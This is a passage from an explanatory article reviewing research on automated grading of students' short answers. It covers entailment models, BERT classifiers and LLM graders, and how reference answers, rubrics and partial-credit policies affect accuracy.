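The "contradiction" label is often wrong, even though it looks like the safest ground for refusing a mark. *Open-Ended Scrum Framework Questions in a Software Engineering Course* (Pecuchova, 2025) contains 528 answers from 66 students at a Slovak university to questions about Scrum, a method of organising software projects, with reference answers taken from the course materials. A related article in the *International Journal of Artificial Intelligence in Education* (2025), with the same first author, reports that many correct answers were classed as contradicting the reference.

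One such question asked students what they considered the disadvantages of Scrum. The reference answer might mention frequent meetings, while a student mentions the difficulty of predicting costs. Both points can be true, so the correct label is neutral. But developers train many entailment models on sentence pairs that people wrote for the purpose, often as descriptions of a single scene. If one sentence describes a man sleeping and the other describes him playing the guitar, the label is contradiction. A model trained on such pairs can easily treat two different correct points as contradictory descriptions of the same thing.

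Details cause similar trouble. Another question asked for the meaning of "sprint", a fixed period in which a Scrum team completes a piece of work. If the reference gives the length as one to four weeks and the student writes "two weeks", the numbers differ even though the answers are compatible.

Negative words are another likely cause, because they often occur in real contradictions. For example, the correct answer "won't be done only at a specific time" contains a negative word, while the examiners' answer, "can be done at any time", does not.

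Students also answer questions without repeating them. "Fertilisation" is a correct reply to "What does asexual reproduction not need?" But if a grader compares it with the reference answer "Asexual reproduction does not need fertilisation" without seeing the question, the reply can look like a claim that fertilisation takes place.

Some routine text preparation would make these errors worse. Pecuchova removed punctuation and stop words (very common words such as "the") before analysing the vocabulary of the answers. That is harmless for counting nouns and verbs, but standard stop-word lists often include "not", which an entailment model needs.

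Frias' results give another reason for caution. On one set of instructions, an entailment model separated faithful rewrites from harmful ones fairly well, ranking a random pair correctly 83% of the time. On a second set, written separately, it was correct 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The second set had only 40 items, so the true figure could be much higher or lower, but a teacher who had tried the model only on the first set would have expected far too much of it on the second.

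### What a classifier learns from marked answers

A single reference answer gives only one wording that earns full marks. Answers that humans have already marked also show which other ideas earn credit, which omissions the examiner forgives, and which mistakes students tend to make. If markers have repeatedly accepted "molten rock" for "magma" and rejected "the forces are equal", a classifier can learn both decisions without anyone writing rules for them.

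To train a classifier, a developer usually starts with a model such as BERT. The model predicts a mark for an answer, then an algorithm compares the prediction with the human mark and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. This is repeated over thousands of examples. The procedure does not require the model to identify the reason for a mark. Similarity scorers and trained classifiers can both reward an answer for using the right topical words when the student has not understood the topic.

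A classifier for a single question typically needs a few hundred marked answers, whereas Desmarais and colleagues used 15 to fit a curve. Even a large set contains few mistakes to learn from if nearly every student gets full marks, as on some of the Texas questions. The classifier also works only for the question it was trained on, and universities often change their exam questions every year to prevent cheating.

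Developers can get round this by training one model on many questions and giving it the question and reference answer along with the student's response. Gobrecht, Tuma and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Human Subjectivity and Error*, did so with past exams from IU International University of Applied Sciences in Germany, in subjects from the humanities to engineering. Their model also received the maximum number of points for each question, which ranged from 6 to 18, and predicted the answer's score.

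One of their examples shows how much an answer that earns credit can differ from its reference. The question asked about effectiveness and efficiency, and the reference defined efficiency as a ratio of outputs to inputs in monetary terms. The student explained that water is an effective way to put out a fire, and that expensive wine would also put it out but wouldn't be efficient. The answer officially received 4 out of 6. Neither fire nor wine appears in the reference, so a plain similarity score would have provided little basis for that mark.

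Gobrecht and colleagues tested the model on questions it had not met in training, and then on whole courses it had not met.

| | New questions | New courses |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error, in points | 1.32 | 1.44 |
| Mean absolute error, as a share of the available points | 15.6% | 18.6% |
| RMSE, in points | 2.27 | 2.41 |
| Error on 6-point questions, as a share of the points | 14.9% | 18.0% |
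| Error on 18-point questions, as a share of the points | 25.1% | 28.9% |

Moving to an unfamiliar course added only about 3 percentage points to the error, which suggests that much of what the model had learned about comparing an answer with a reference carried over. The errors were still large, averaging about one point on a 6-point question from a new course. The RMSE is also well above the mean absolute error, which happens when many small errors accompany some very large ones. Questions worth 18 points had the highest error, perhaps partly because the training data contained few of them.

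In a second experiment, four tutors from the university re-marked 1,600 of the exam answers, 100 from each of 16 courses, without seeing the official marks. The model's median absolute error against the official marks was 44% smaller than the tutors'. Gobrecht and colleagues concluded that the model marked more consistently than people.

That comparison favoured the model in two ways. First, the model had learned from marks awarded in the same university's exams, so it could have picked up the official markers' habits, whereas the tutors were qualified in their courses but had never marked exams in them. Experience of a particular examiner's standards seems to help people too, as it may have helped the second expert in the study by Gurin Schleifer and colleagues, but a program that learns from thousands of official marks gets much more of it than a tutor new to the course. Second, a median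 hides the worst errors, because the less accurate half of the marks could be wildly wrong without changing it.

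## Language models marking against a reference answer

A classifier learns an examiner's standards from thousands of marked answers. An LLM can mark without those examples because a teacher can describe the standards in words, so its marks depend heavily on what the teacher writes.

### What the grader receives and returns

The marking software sends the model a prompt, which usually contains the question, the reference answer, the student's answer, the number of marks available and marking instructions. It may also contain a rubric or a few answers that a teacher has already marked. The model returns a mark and, if instructed to, an explanation.

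The software then has to find the mark in the reply. Chang and Ginter (2024), in *Automatic Short Answer Grading for Finnish with ChatGPT*, asked GPT-4 to mark 2,000 exam answers and reply in a set format. When the prompt contained no marked examples, 659 replies broke the format, mostly by adding quotation marks. No replies broke it when the prompt included examples.

In early trials, Chang and Ginter also found that marking got worse when they put several students' answers into one prompt, so they sent the answers one at a time. However, a simple LLM grader has no memory of its earlier decisions, as *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) points out. A human marker who has just accepted "molten rock" can go back and correct an earlier rejection, but a model that sees each answer alone can't detect the inconsistency.

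### One example of a correct answer, or the required content

A prompt can include a reference answer without specifying whether it is one example of a correct answer or what every answer has to contain. These two invented prompts differ only on that point.

> Give the student's answer 1 mark or 0. The reference answer is one example of a correct answer. Give the mark to any correct answer, even if it makes a different point.
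>
> Question: Give one way in which asexual reproduction in plants differs from sexual reproduction.
>
> Reference answer: It can be done at any time.
>
> Student's answer: It only needs one parent.

> Give the student's answer 1 mark or 0. The reference answer states the content required for the mark. Give the mark only to an answer that expresses this content, in any words.
>
> Question: Give one way in which asexual reproduction in plants differs from sexual reproduction.
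>
> Reference answer: It can be done at any time.
>
> Student's answer: It only needs one parent.

The student's answer is correct, but a model gives it the mark only when following the first prompt, not the second. The table adds two other answers.

| Student's answer | Reference as an example | Reference as required content |
|---|---|---|
| "It only needs one parent" | 1 | 0 |
| "You do not have to wait until spring" | 1 | 1 |
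| "It can be done at any time because insects carry the pollen" | 0 | 1 |

Both prompts allow paraphrase, so the answer about spring earns the mark under both. The third answer contains the required point and a false explanation, since asexual reproduction involves no pollen. The second prompt gives the model no reason to withhold the mark, although a teacher could add an instruction to reject answers that contain errors.

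The first prompt suits questions with several right answers, but it relies on the biology the model learned in training. The second is better when the examiner wants one particular thing, such as the term "homeostasis". If a teacher leaves this instruction out, the approach used may depend on the model.

Real prompts often mix the two. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, told language models to compare each answer strictly with a model solution and not to invent their own criteria, but also to credit a different method if it was "clearly correct". That is a sensible compromise, but the model still has to judge whether a different method is clearly correct.

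### Three models on 996 science answers

In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, Zhao and Li (2026) had three models mark the same 996 answers from SciEntsBank, a widely used collection of school science answers with official labels. They identify the models only as GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen. The models scored each answer from 0 to 4 on five criteria: whether it covered the required concepts, related them correctly, gave enough reasoning, avoided contradicting the reference answer, and stayed on the subject. Each model marked every answer three times. Zhao and Li accepted an answer if its average score was at least 3.

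Their error rates imply that about 250 of the answers were officially correct and 746 were not, which gives the percentages below.

| Model | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 77 (31%) | 77 (10%) | 84.5% |
| DeepSeek | 73 (29%) | 86 (12%) | 84.0% |
| Qianwen | 125 (50%) | 44 (6%) | 83.0% |
| Average of all three | 103 (41%) | 53 (7%) | 84.3% |

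GPT was three times as likely to mismark a correct answer as a wrong one. It made 77 errors in each direction, but the collection contains three times as many wrong answers as correct ones. Its agreement of 84.5% is only 9.5 percentage points above the 75% that a program would reach by rejecting every answer.

Qianwen rejected half the correct answers, partly because the cut-off was too high for the scores it gave. It gave correct answers an average of 2.92, just below the 3 needed to pass. With a cut-off of 2.5, it would have rejected 21% of the correct answers and accepted 20% of the wrong ones. A teacher who switches models may therefore need to reset the cut-off, as with similarity scores.

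The scoring guide may have contributed too. A short, correct answer can lose points for omitting reasoning that the question did not require. Zhao and Li did not test a simpler prompt, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The models were much better at ranking answers than at deciding which ones passed. Given one correct and one wrong answer picked at random, GPT scores the correct one higher about 91% of the time, compared with 74% for a simple count of shared words. The models also gave low scores, between 1.1 and 1.5 on average, to answers that contradicted the reference, an error that similarity scores often miss. Answers officially labelled "partially correct incomplete" averaged about 2.5. These count as wrong in the table, so many of the false acceptances were probably incomplete rather than mistaken.

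Marks also varied when a model marked the same answer again. Two runs of GPT gave the same average score only 36% of the time, compared with 72% for DeepSeek. The typical gap between GPT's runs was 0.24 points, which makes no difference to most answers but can decide the result for one near the cut-off.

All three models' marks differed from the official labels on the same 89 answers. The models may share a weakness, or some of the labels may be mistaken. No teacher re-marked the answers for this study, so there is no way to tell.

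### Marking from examples without a reference answer

Seuti and Ray Choudhury tested three models on the 14 datasets in their benchmark. The prompts they published contain no reference answer, so they test whether a model can infer the examiner's standard. Depending on the version, the prompt gives the model five marked answers, some general marking rules, or instructions to work out what the student probably understood.

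GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout showed modest agreement with human marks. Each model's average quadratic weighted kappa was between 0.34 and 0.43 for short answers and between 0.42 and 0.43 for essays. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current models would probably do better.

Marked examples helped on some subjects and hurt on others. On chemistry answers, Gemini reached a kappa of 0.70 with five examples and 0.51 with general rules. On a set of engineering answers, it reached 0.26 with the rules but −0.20, worse than chance, with the examples. Five examples may be too few to show why an examiner gave each mark.

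Examples from a different dataset also made short-answer marking worse. When Seuti and Ray Choudhury used marked science answers as examples for marking Chinese students' English writing tasks, agreement fell by between 9% and 17%. Those tasks include letters and short compositions, so the drop is unsurprising and is weak evidence of what would happen if examples were moved from one science question to another.

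A reference answer does not always help. Seuti and Ray Choudhury cite a 2024 study by Kortemeyer in which GPT-4 marked answers from SciEntsBank and a set of answers about electric circuits slightly more accurately without the reference answers. The questions are fairly elementary, so GPT-4 presumably knew most of the answers.

### Harsh marks in Sydney, lenient marks in Turku

Jade and Yartsev (2025), in *ChatGPT for automated grading of short answer questions in mechanical ventilation*, compared ChatGPT's marking with a human expert's on a University of Sydney postgraduate course about caring for patients who need a machine to breathe. ChatGPT marked 557 answers from 215 students, using the same rubrics as the expert. Its marks out of 10 were on average 1.34 points lower than the expert's, and it tended not to give full marks. The two marks differed by more than one point on more than 60%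 of the answers.

Jade and Yartsev had ChatGPT mark the answers in five sessions and averaged the results. The sessions agreed closely, so the harshness was consistent and averaging could not remove it.

Model and human marks agreed best on checklist items, such as one that gave a mark for each of four treatments the student named, though agreement was weak even there. They agreed less on items that required judging quality. One rubric gave a full mark for an answer that was "correct, well structured and detailed" and half a mark for one that was merely correct. A model and a person can agree on what an answer means and still disagree about whether it is detailed. Jade and Yartsev suggest, but did not test, that terminology may also have caused errors, for example if a student wrote "PEEP titration" and the rubric had "PEEP optimization" (both mean adjusting the air pressure in the lungs).

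A year earlier, models had erred in the other direction, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 marking more leniently than the teachers in nearly every comparison Chang and Ginter made. Their 2,000 answers came from 100 questions on ten courses at the University of Turku in Finland. On 14 questions, GPT-3.5 gave all 20 answers the same mark, which was full marks for 13 of those questions. GPT-4 did better, particularly when given marked examples. With them, its quadratic weighted kappa was at least 0.6 on 44 of the 100 questions.

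These models had no reference answer or marking criteria, which could explain some of their leniency, since a fluent and relevant answer looks good if nothing shows what is missing. But in *Using Large Language Models for Automated Grading of Student Writing about Science* (2024), GPT-4 was more lenient than the instructors even with the instructors' own answers and rubrics, so that can't be the whole explanation.

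At least four things could change the direction of the error.

The share of correct answers rejected depends partly on which model does the marking. Zhao and Li gave three models the same answers and instructions, and one rejected half the correct answers while the other two rejected about 30%.

Adding marked examples to the prompt can also bring a model's strictness closer to that of human markers. Teachers in Turku failed 59 of the 200 answers on pass-or-fail questions, while GPT-3.5 failed 18 without marked examples and 53 with them. Yeadon and colleagues found that five models marked physics essays more strictly than humans did, giving an average of 52 out of 100 compared with 66. Adding marked essays to the prompt raised the models' average to 64 but did not make them any better at ranking the essays, although the human markers hardly agreed on the ranking either.

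The subject may also affect how well models mark. Jade and Yartsev suspect that models learn little about a specialism as narrow as mechanical ventilation. A model that does not recognise a sound but unusual treatment would probably mark it down, whereas an expert could draw on experience with patients.

Finally, the human marker, rather than the model, may be unusually harsh or generous. A model's score of 6 out of 10 looks harsh beside one teacher's 7 and lenient beside another's 5. In Turku, one question asked who the surgeon Ambroise Paré was and when he had an impact. A student described his treatment of gunshot wounds correctly but put him in the 17th century. GPT-3.5 failed the answer in one test because Paré worked in the 16th century, but the teacher passed it, having also passed an answer that put him in the 18th. The question itself gave no sign that the date hardly mattered.

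The Sydney and Turku studies differ in all four respects, so comparing them can't show which one caused their results to differ. A teacher can still check whether a model is more lenient or harsher than they are in a particular course by marking a sample of answers and comparing their average mark with the model's. The teacher can then easily shift the marks or change the prompt. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* treats leniency as a setting, with a "baseline" and a "liberal" version of the marking policy.

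### Rubrics and keyword shortcuts

An analytic rubric splits an answer into points that are marked separately. In *Unveiling Scoring Processes*, Wu, Saraf and colleagues (2024) tested whether such rubrics helped the model Mixtral mark middle-school science. They used 100 answers to each of 12 questions. Human markers had already sorted the answers into two or three levels of quality.

| What Mixtral used | Share of answers placed at the right level |
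|---|---|
| No analytic rubric | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by people | 50.4% |
| Its own rubric, after seeing people's rubrics for the other 11 questions | 49.4% |
| The same, plus a general description of each level | 54.6% |
| Its own rubric, after seeing the other rubrics and up to five marked answers | 48.4% |

The levels were equally common in the test, so guessing would be right between a third and half of the time. Without a rubric, Mixtral did no better than guessing. With a human rubric, its accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points, but it still put half the answers at the wrong level.

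Mixtral's rubric resembled the human rubric much less when Mixtral saw the marked answers before writing it. One question asked students to explain how heating water changes the movement of its molecules. Mixtral's rules included "The model shows the water molecules before and after heating", where "model" means the student's explanation. A student can satisfy that rule by mentioning the molecules, without saying that they move faster.

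Wu and colleagues call this a shortcut. These keyword rules were almost as accurate as the human rubric, perhaps because students who use the right terms usually understand the science. The rules would become less accurate if students found out about them and began to write keywords without an explanation.

Xiaoming Zhai, one of the researchers, describes a similar problem as "over-inferring" in the University of Georgia's account of the study. When a student mentions that the temperature rises, the model treats this as evidence that the student knows the particles speed up. A human marker would not assume so much. However, the paper's evidence comes mainly from the rules that Mixtral wrote, and it does not show how often Mixtral gave marks for keywords alone.

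Mixtral is also an old model from late 2023, when it was comparable to GPT-3.5, so its accuracy is no guide to what current models can do. But *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, reports that recent models still write rubrics that favour surface features such as format and length. In one set of 1,147 difficult comparisons, replacing those rubrics with human ones improved accuracy by 27% on average. The comparisons did not involve students' answers, though, and the 2024 study of science writing found no significant difference between GPT-4's rubrics and the instructors'.

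*Grade Like a Human* (2024) found that detailed rubrics improved LLM marking on questions about operating systems but made it worse on the Texas computer science questions. Its explanation is that the models needed the detail on the operating systems questions, which they could not answer unaided, but were hindered by it on easier material.

### Near-human agreement on questions with one right answer

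The strongest results for reference answers come from research on testing AI systems. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) took difficult multiple-choice questions, removed the choices and had AI systems answer in their own words. A second model was given the question, the reference answer and the response, and decided whether the response matched the reference answer.

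Human markers did the same job, spending more than a minute on each response and using web searches and calculators. The best recent models agreed with a human marker about as well as two human markers agreed with each other. Even a small model that could run on an ordinary laptop came close.

The reference answer made a large difference. Comparing a response with a reference is usually easier than working out whether the response is right. Chandak and colleagues used Scott's pi, a close relative of Cohen's kappa, to measure agreement on mathematics questions, where a program could check the answers reliably. The language model DeepSeek V3 scored 0.98 with the reference and 0.72 without it. A model with less than 1% as many parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) scored 0.97 with the reference.

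These results do not apply directly to classrooms, because AI systems wrote all the responses. AI systems tend to write complete, correctly spelled sentences, whereas students often leave the marker to guess what they mean. Chandak and colleagues also did not test whether the model would wrongly accept a vague response or one that named several possible answers.

The selection of questions matters even more. Chandak and colleagues compared models with human markers only on questions that were clear without the answer options and had a single correct answer, which removed more than half of them. The human markers also judged the responses against the reference. The study therefore shows that models recognise a paraphrase of the reference about as well as people do, but not what happens when a correct answer makes a different point.

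### Correct answers that the reference omits

In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), models marked 624 answers to factual questions as right or wrong by comparing them with reference answers. They wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. A match with the reference was therefore nearly always enough to justify the mark, but a mismatch was much weaker evidence that an answer was wrong.

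This failure differs from those of exact matching, even though students would see the same result. An LLM can recognise that "you do not have to wait until spring" means "at any time", but it can't find "only needs one parent" in a reference that mentions only timing. A better model will not solve this if the prompt requires answers to contain the reference's content. Entailment models have a related problem when they treat a second correct point as a contradiction of the first.

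A teacher could tell the model to accept any correct answer, but it may then accept wrong answers instead of rejecting correct ones. When Chandak and colleagues had DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini judge responses without a reference, more than 80% of the models' errors came from accepting wrong answers. The questions were very hard, so models would presumably make fewer such errors on school science.

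The safer solution is to give the model more to compare each answer with. Chandak and colleagues recommend listing several correct answers when a question has more than one. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* recommends giving the grader independent facts for cases the references do not settle. For a class quiz, a textbook page might serve the same purpose.

### When the reference answer is wrong

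Teachers also make mistakes in their keys, and a model that follows a wrong key will penalise the students who got the question right. Yeadon and colleagues tested this with 1,151 physics questions from British school exams and university textbooks, most worth one or two marks. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, and three people marked them. Five models then marked the same answers with no solution, with the correct solution, and with a false one that contained an error such as a reversed sign or a number ten times too large.

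The table shows the average size of the models' errors as a share of the available marks. For comparison, the individual human markers differed from their agreed mark by 5.1%.

| Model | No solution | Correct solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.0% | 6.5% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9.2% | 7.0% | 21.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13.1% | 8.3% | 38.1% |
| Grok 4.1 | 11.2% | 10.1% | 38.4% |
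| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.5% | 11.2% | 36.9% |

The correct solution improved every model's marking, while the false one made it worse than having no solution. The models therefore followed a wrong key even on questions they could mark reasonably well without a key. With the false solution, the 652 answers that deserved full marks lost an average of 29% to 60% of their marks, depending on the model, and some got almost none.

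The instruction to be strict probably contributed to this. The prompt allowed for a different correct method, but that would not have helped much, because these answers differed from the false solution in their result, not only in their method. Yeadon and colleagues also asked for a mark without reasoning. In a small trial with DeepSeek, asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced errors both when the model was given no solution and when it was given a correct one.

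Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, found that older models often ignored a false reference. The researchers replaced the reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones. For each question, the models then marked one answer that agreed with the true reference and one that agreed with the false one. The researchers counted a decision as accurate if it followed the reference the model had received, whether true or false.

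On a set of science questions, GPT-4o followed the correct reference 98.5% of the time but a randomly chosen false one only 49.8% of the time. GPT-5 followed the randomly chosen false reference 95.3% of the time. When the false reference was plausible, GPT-4o followed it 77.1% of the time and GPT-5 followed it 98.1% of the time.

Lee and colleagues treat ignoring the reference as a failure, which it can be when a fact has changed since the model's training or a course uses its own definition. But a teacher who has typed the wrong answer into a key would want the model to ignore it. GPT-5 is the more dangerous grader in that case, because it would reject nearly every correct answer.

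GPT-4o would not necessarily have helped those students, though. Accuracy fell most on answers that agreed with the false reference, because the models often rejected them. A grader that rejected those answers as false, and true answers for not matching the reference, would score exactly 50%. GPT-4o's 49.8% may come largely from rejecting both kinds of answer.

On the same science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy with true and false references differed by 48.7 percentage points. A more direct instruction to follow the reference reduced the gap to 34.1 points, while asking the model to reason step by step increased it to 66.2. Reasoning seems to have made GPT-4o rely more on its prior knowledge.

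Neither study used real mistakes from teachers' answer keys, which are probably rarer and harder to spot. But a teacher can check for them with little effort by having the model mark a few answers with the reference and again without it. If many answers that pass without the reference fail with it, the key may be wrong or incomplete.

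## Partial credit for answers that are partly right

When a question is worth several marks, a grader needs a policy for answers that are partly right. Examiners use different policies, so a grader can understand an answer and still give it the wrong mark. If a teacher doesn't specify a policy in an LLM's prompt, the choice is left to the model.

### How mark schemes divide up the marks

AQA's *GCSE Biology 8461/2F Paper 2 Foundation Tier Mark scheme* (2022), for an exam that 16-year-olds sit in England, contains most of the common policies on partial credit.

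All-or-nothing marking is the strictest approach. For example, one question asks for a lowest and a highest temperature, and students must get both right to earn the single mark. This suits questions where half an answer is of little use.

Most of the paper gives one mark per point. A question on the causes of extinction is worth three marks, and students can choose from a list of ten causes that includes drought, ice ages and global warming. A student who names those three gets full marks, while one who names none of them but writes "climate change" gets one mark.

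Examiners often use levels to mark long answers. A six-mark question on contraception, for example, has three levels. An answer that simply states points earns 1 or 2 marks, one that makes relevant points with some attempt at logic earns 3 or 4, and a detailed, logically linked account earns 5 or 6. The examiner chooses the level that fits the whole answer best and does not penalise small weaknesses. Students can reach the top level without covering everything on the examiners' list.

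Some policies take marks away for errors. If students give more responses than the question asks for, AQA applies the rule "right + wrong = wrong", and each error cancels one correct response. A student asked to name two magnetic materials gets one mark out of two for "iron, steel, tin" because tin is not magnetic. "Cobalt, nickel, nail" gets both marks because the board treats "nail" as neutral. Without this rule, students could list everything they can think of and let the examiner pick out the right answers. When answers are marked by levels, a contradiction only rules out full marks.

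With calculations, the opposite concern is that a student could lose every later mark because of one slip. Suppose students must double a population of 200 bacteria twice. A student who mistakenly doubles 200 to 300, then correctly doubles 300 to 600, loses the mark for the first step but can still get the mark for the second. Examiners call this an error carried forward.

AQA withholds full marks for a correct result reached through faulty working, but may still give some marks. Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, gave zero when a language model answering university physics problems had forced flawed steps to produce the right number.

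### One answer about carbon monoxide under several policies

Suppose a three-mark question asks why carbon monoxide from cigarette smoke makes exercise harder. Students get one mark for saying that carbon monoxide binds to haemoglobin, the protein in red blood cells that carries oxygen. They get a second for saying that the blood then carries less oxygen, and a third for saying that the muscles therefore release less energy from food.

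A student writes that carbon monoxide "takes oxygen's place on red blood cells, so muscles get less oxygen and make more energy". The first clause is a fair description of binding to haemoglobin, though it does not name haemoglobin. The student is also right that muscles get less oxygen, but they then make less energy, not more.

| Policy | Binding | Oxygen | Energy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
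| All-or-nothing | Right | Right | Wrong | 0 |
| One mark per point | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| One mark per point, and a contradiction costs a mark | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| One mark per point, and the word "haemoglobin" is essential | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An examiner who insisted on "haemoglobin" and also took off a mark for the contradiction would give 0. An examiner marking by levels could give 2, if they reserved 3 marks for a complete explanation and gave 2 for a linked explanation with one mistake.

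The rule for contradictions also needs to specify how many marks an error cancels. When AQA writes "do not accept" beside a wording, that wording cancels only the mark it is attached to. The student has already lost the energy mark, so under AQA's rule the total would stay at 2.

Carrying the error forward doesn't help this student, because getting less oxygen doesn't make muscles release more energy. It could help another who writes that carbon monoxide "binds to haemoglobin, so the blood carries more oxygen and the muscles release more energy". That answer earns 1 mark when marked by points, but an examiner who gave credit for reasoning correctly from the mistake about oxygen would give it 2. Examiners mainly use this policy for calculations, and there is a good case for keeping it there, since in an explanation it can reward a false conclusion.

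Software can calculate most of these totals from the same set of decisions. Let *b*, *o* and *e* each be 1 if the answer makes the point about binding, oxygen or energy, and 0 if it does not. Let *d* be the number of contradictions. Then:

- one mark per point = b + o + e
- all-or-nothing = 3 × b × o × e
- one mark off per contradiction = b + o + e − d, or 0 if that is negative

For this student *b* = 1, *o* = 1, *e* = 0 and *d* = 1, which gives 2, 0 and 1. If a program records each decision separately, a teacher can change the policy later without marking the answers again. The total alone isn't enough, because a 1 could mean that the student left out a required word or contradicted themselves.

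The markers in this example all interpret the answer the same way, yet they can differ by two marks out of three. The Open University's tutors disagreed over "The forces are equal" partly because some wanted to give credit for a half-right answer. When a study reports that a program was one mark away from the examiner, the program may have misinterpreted the answer or applied a different policy on partial credit.

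### Two biology questions with ten criteria each

Gurin Schleifer and colleagues removed much of that ambiguity by replacing the overall mark with ten yes-or-no criteria. They used two questions, one on why carbon monoxide from smoking makes exercise harder and one on why anaemia, a shortage of red blood cells, does too. A typical criterion is whether the answer mentions a change in the amount or rate of energy production. The 152 students in the test answered both questions in Hebrew, giving 304 answers.

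The study compared each marker's decisions with those of the biology education expert who had written the questions and criteria. A second expert and a fine-tuned version of BERT marked all the answers. The BERT version had a separate classifier for each criterion on each question, trained on the answers of 669 earlier students. For each criterion, the LLMs received only instructions and ten marked examples, five that met it and five that did not. Each model made every decision three times, and the study used the majority result.

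The table shows the average number of criteria, out of ten, on which each marker differed from the first expert. The last three columns give this average for answers that the first expert judged to meet none, half or all of the criteria.

| Marker | Question | All answers | None met | Five met | All ten met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second expert | Smoking | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Second expert | Anaemia | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
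| Fine-tuned BERT | Smoking | 0.79 | 0.09 | 1.12 | 0.27 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | Anaemia | 0.88 | 0.17 | 1.50 | 1.18 |
| GPT-5.2 | Smoking | 1.66 | 1.10 | 2.70 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.2 | Anaemia | 1.42 | 0.71 | 2.33 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Smoking | 0.91 | 0.80 | 1.30 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anaemia | 3.86 | 5.57 | 4.00 | 2.18 |

GPT-5.2 marked complete answers almost perfectly but got more than a quarter of the criteria wrong on half-right answers about smoking. It did worst on answers that met six criteria, where it misjudged an average of 2.96. BERT also did worse on half-right answers, but the drop was smaller. The second expert showed no clear drop, so half-right answers were not especially hard for a person who knew the rubric.

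These figures can overstate the error in the total mark. If a model wrongly grants one criterion and wrongly refuses another, the two errors cancel out in the total, but the student still gets misleading feedback. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues argue that this is a real loss, because students with partial understanding are often the best able to use feedback.

They attribute the pattern to very good and very bad answers giving clear signals, while half-right ones require a judgement about what each criterion means. Another possibility is that the models may have been marking partly by general impression. A grader that gave every criterion to answers that seemed good overall and none to the rest would mark very good and very bad answers correctly but get five criteria wrong on a half-right one. GPT-5.2's results look like a milder version of this. It was prompted to consider only one criterion,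 but it was still given the whole answer. The study did not test this possibility.

Claude Opus 4.5 was the best of the LLMs on smoking and by far the worst on anaemia, although the two questions share a rubric. The study does not report the direction of its errors, but some can be inferred. If the expert found that an answer met no criteria, every disagreement must be a criterion that only Claude granted. On anaemia, Claude therefore gave these answers an average of 5.57 marks out of 10. It also withheld about two marks from answers that the expert gave all ten, so it was not simply lenient. The researchers give no cause.

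The second expert may have agreed closely with the first partly because they had practiced together. They had marked about 5% of the earlier students' answers together and another 130 separately, with a kappa of at least 0.89 on every criterion for those 130. The second expert also reviewed the rubric with the first before marking the test answers. Two teachers given only the rubric would probably agree less.

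More examples of the first expert's decisions helped the programs too. With only two examples per criterion, the older model GPT-4o misjudged an average of three or more criteria on answers that met four to six. Ten examples brought its overall figures down to 1.40 and 1.38, slightly better than GPT-5.2's. The prompts came from earlier work with GPT-4o, which may have put the newer models at a disadvantage. The researchers suggest leaving half-right answers to a person until there are enough marked answers to train a classifier.

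### Partial credit in other subjects

Two similar questions in one language are a narrow basis for a general conclusion, but other studies have found the same weakness. Donaldson and colleagues wrote out perfect and flawed physics solutions by hand and had models mark images of them. Several models had an average error close to zero on the perfect solutions, but every model's average error was much higher on the flawed ones. The researchers chose the mistakes themselves from common misconceptions, so real students' scripts might be easier or harder to mark.

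Models also confuse "partly right" with the categories on either side. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), the model's most common error was to label a partially correct answer correct or a correct answer partially correct, and it often labelled irrelevant answers partially correct too. Agreement with the human labels fell as the number of possible labels rose from two to five, which is unsurprising, since finer distinctions leave more room to disagree.

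*Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* tested 17 fairly small models on school science and electronics answers. On the answers that were hardest for the models to grade, they increasingly labelled correct, contradictory and irrelevant answers "partially correct incomplete", and they often marked partly right answers as fully correct. The first error is like that of a marker who gives half marks when in doubt. Half marks are never far from the correct mark, so a measure such as mean absolute error can make this marking look better than it is.

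When a long mathematical proof contains an early mistake, models can give it too much credit or too little. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a proof that applied a sound theorem to a wrongly defined network, so the theorem proved nothing and the proof deserved no marks. Models that added up credit one rubric item at a time missed this and gave marks for the later steps. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a grader penalized some mistakes twice, both by withholding several marks and by applying a general deduction for a major error. This could reduce a solution with substantial progress to 0 out of 7.

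Both failures can happen even when the grader reads the answer correctly, because marking it also requires knowing whether the later steps depend on the mistake and how the examiner wants to handle that. A teacher can at least specify the handling in the prompt, for example by asking the model to credit a later step that would be right if the earlier value were right.

### What "never give partial credit" did to 17 models

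A rule about credit can also break a working grader. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, tested this on two exams at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia. The computer vision exam was worth 35 marks and taken by 570 students, and the machine learning exam was worth about 65 marks and taken by 1,038. Two people independently marked every student's work, and the researchers compared the models' marks with the average of the two. The answers were code, so the study is evidence about credit rules, not about how well models recognise a paraphrase.

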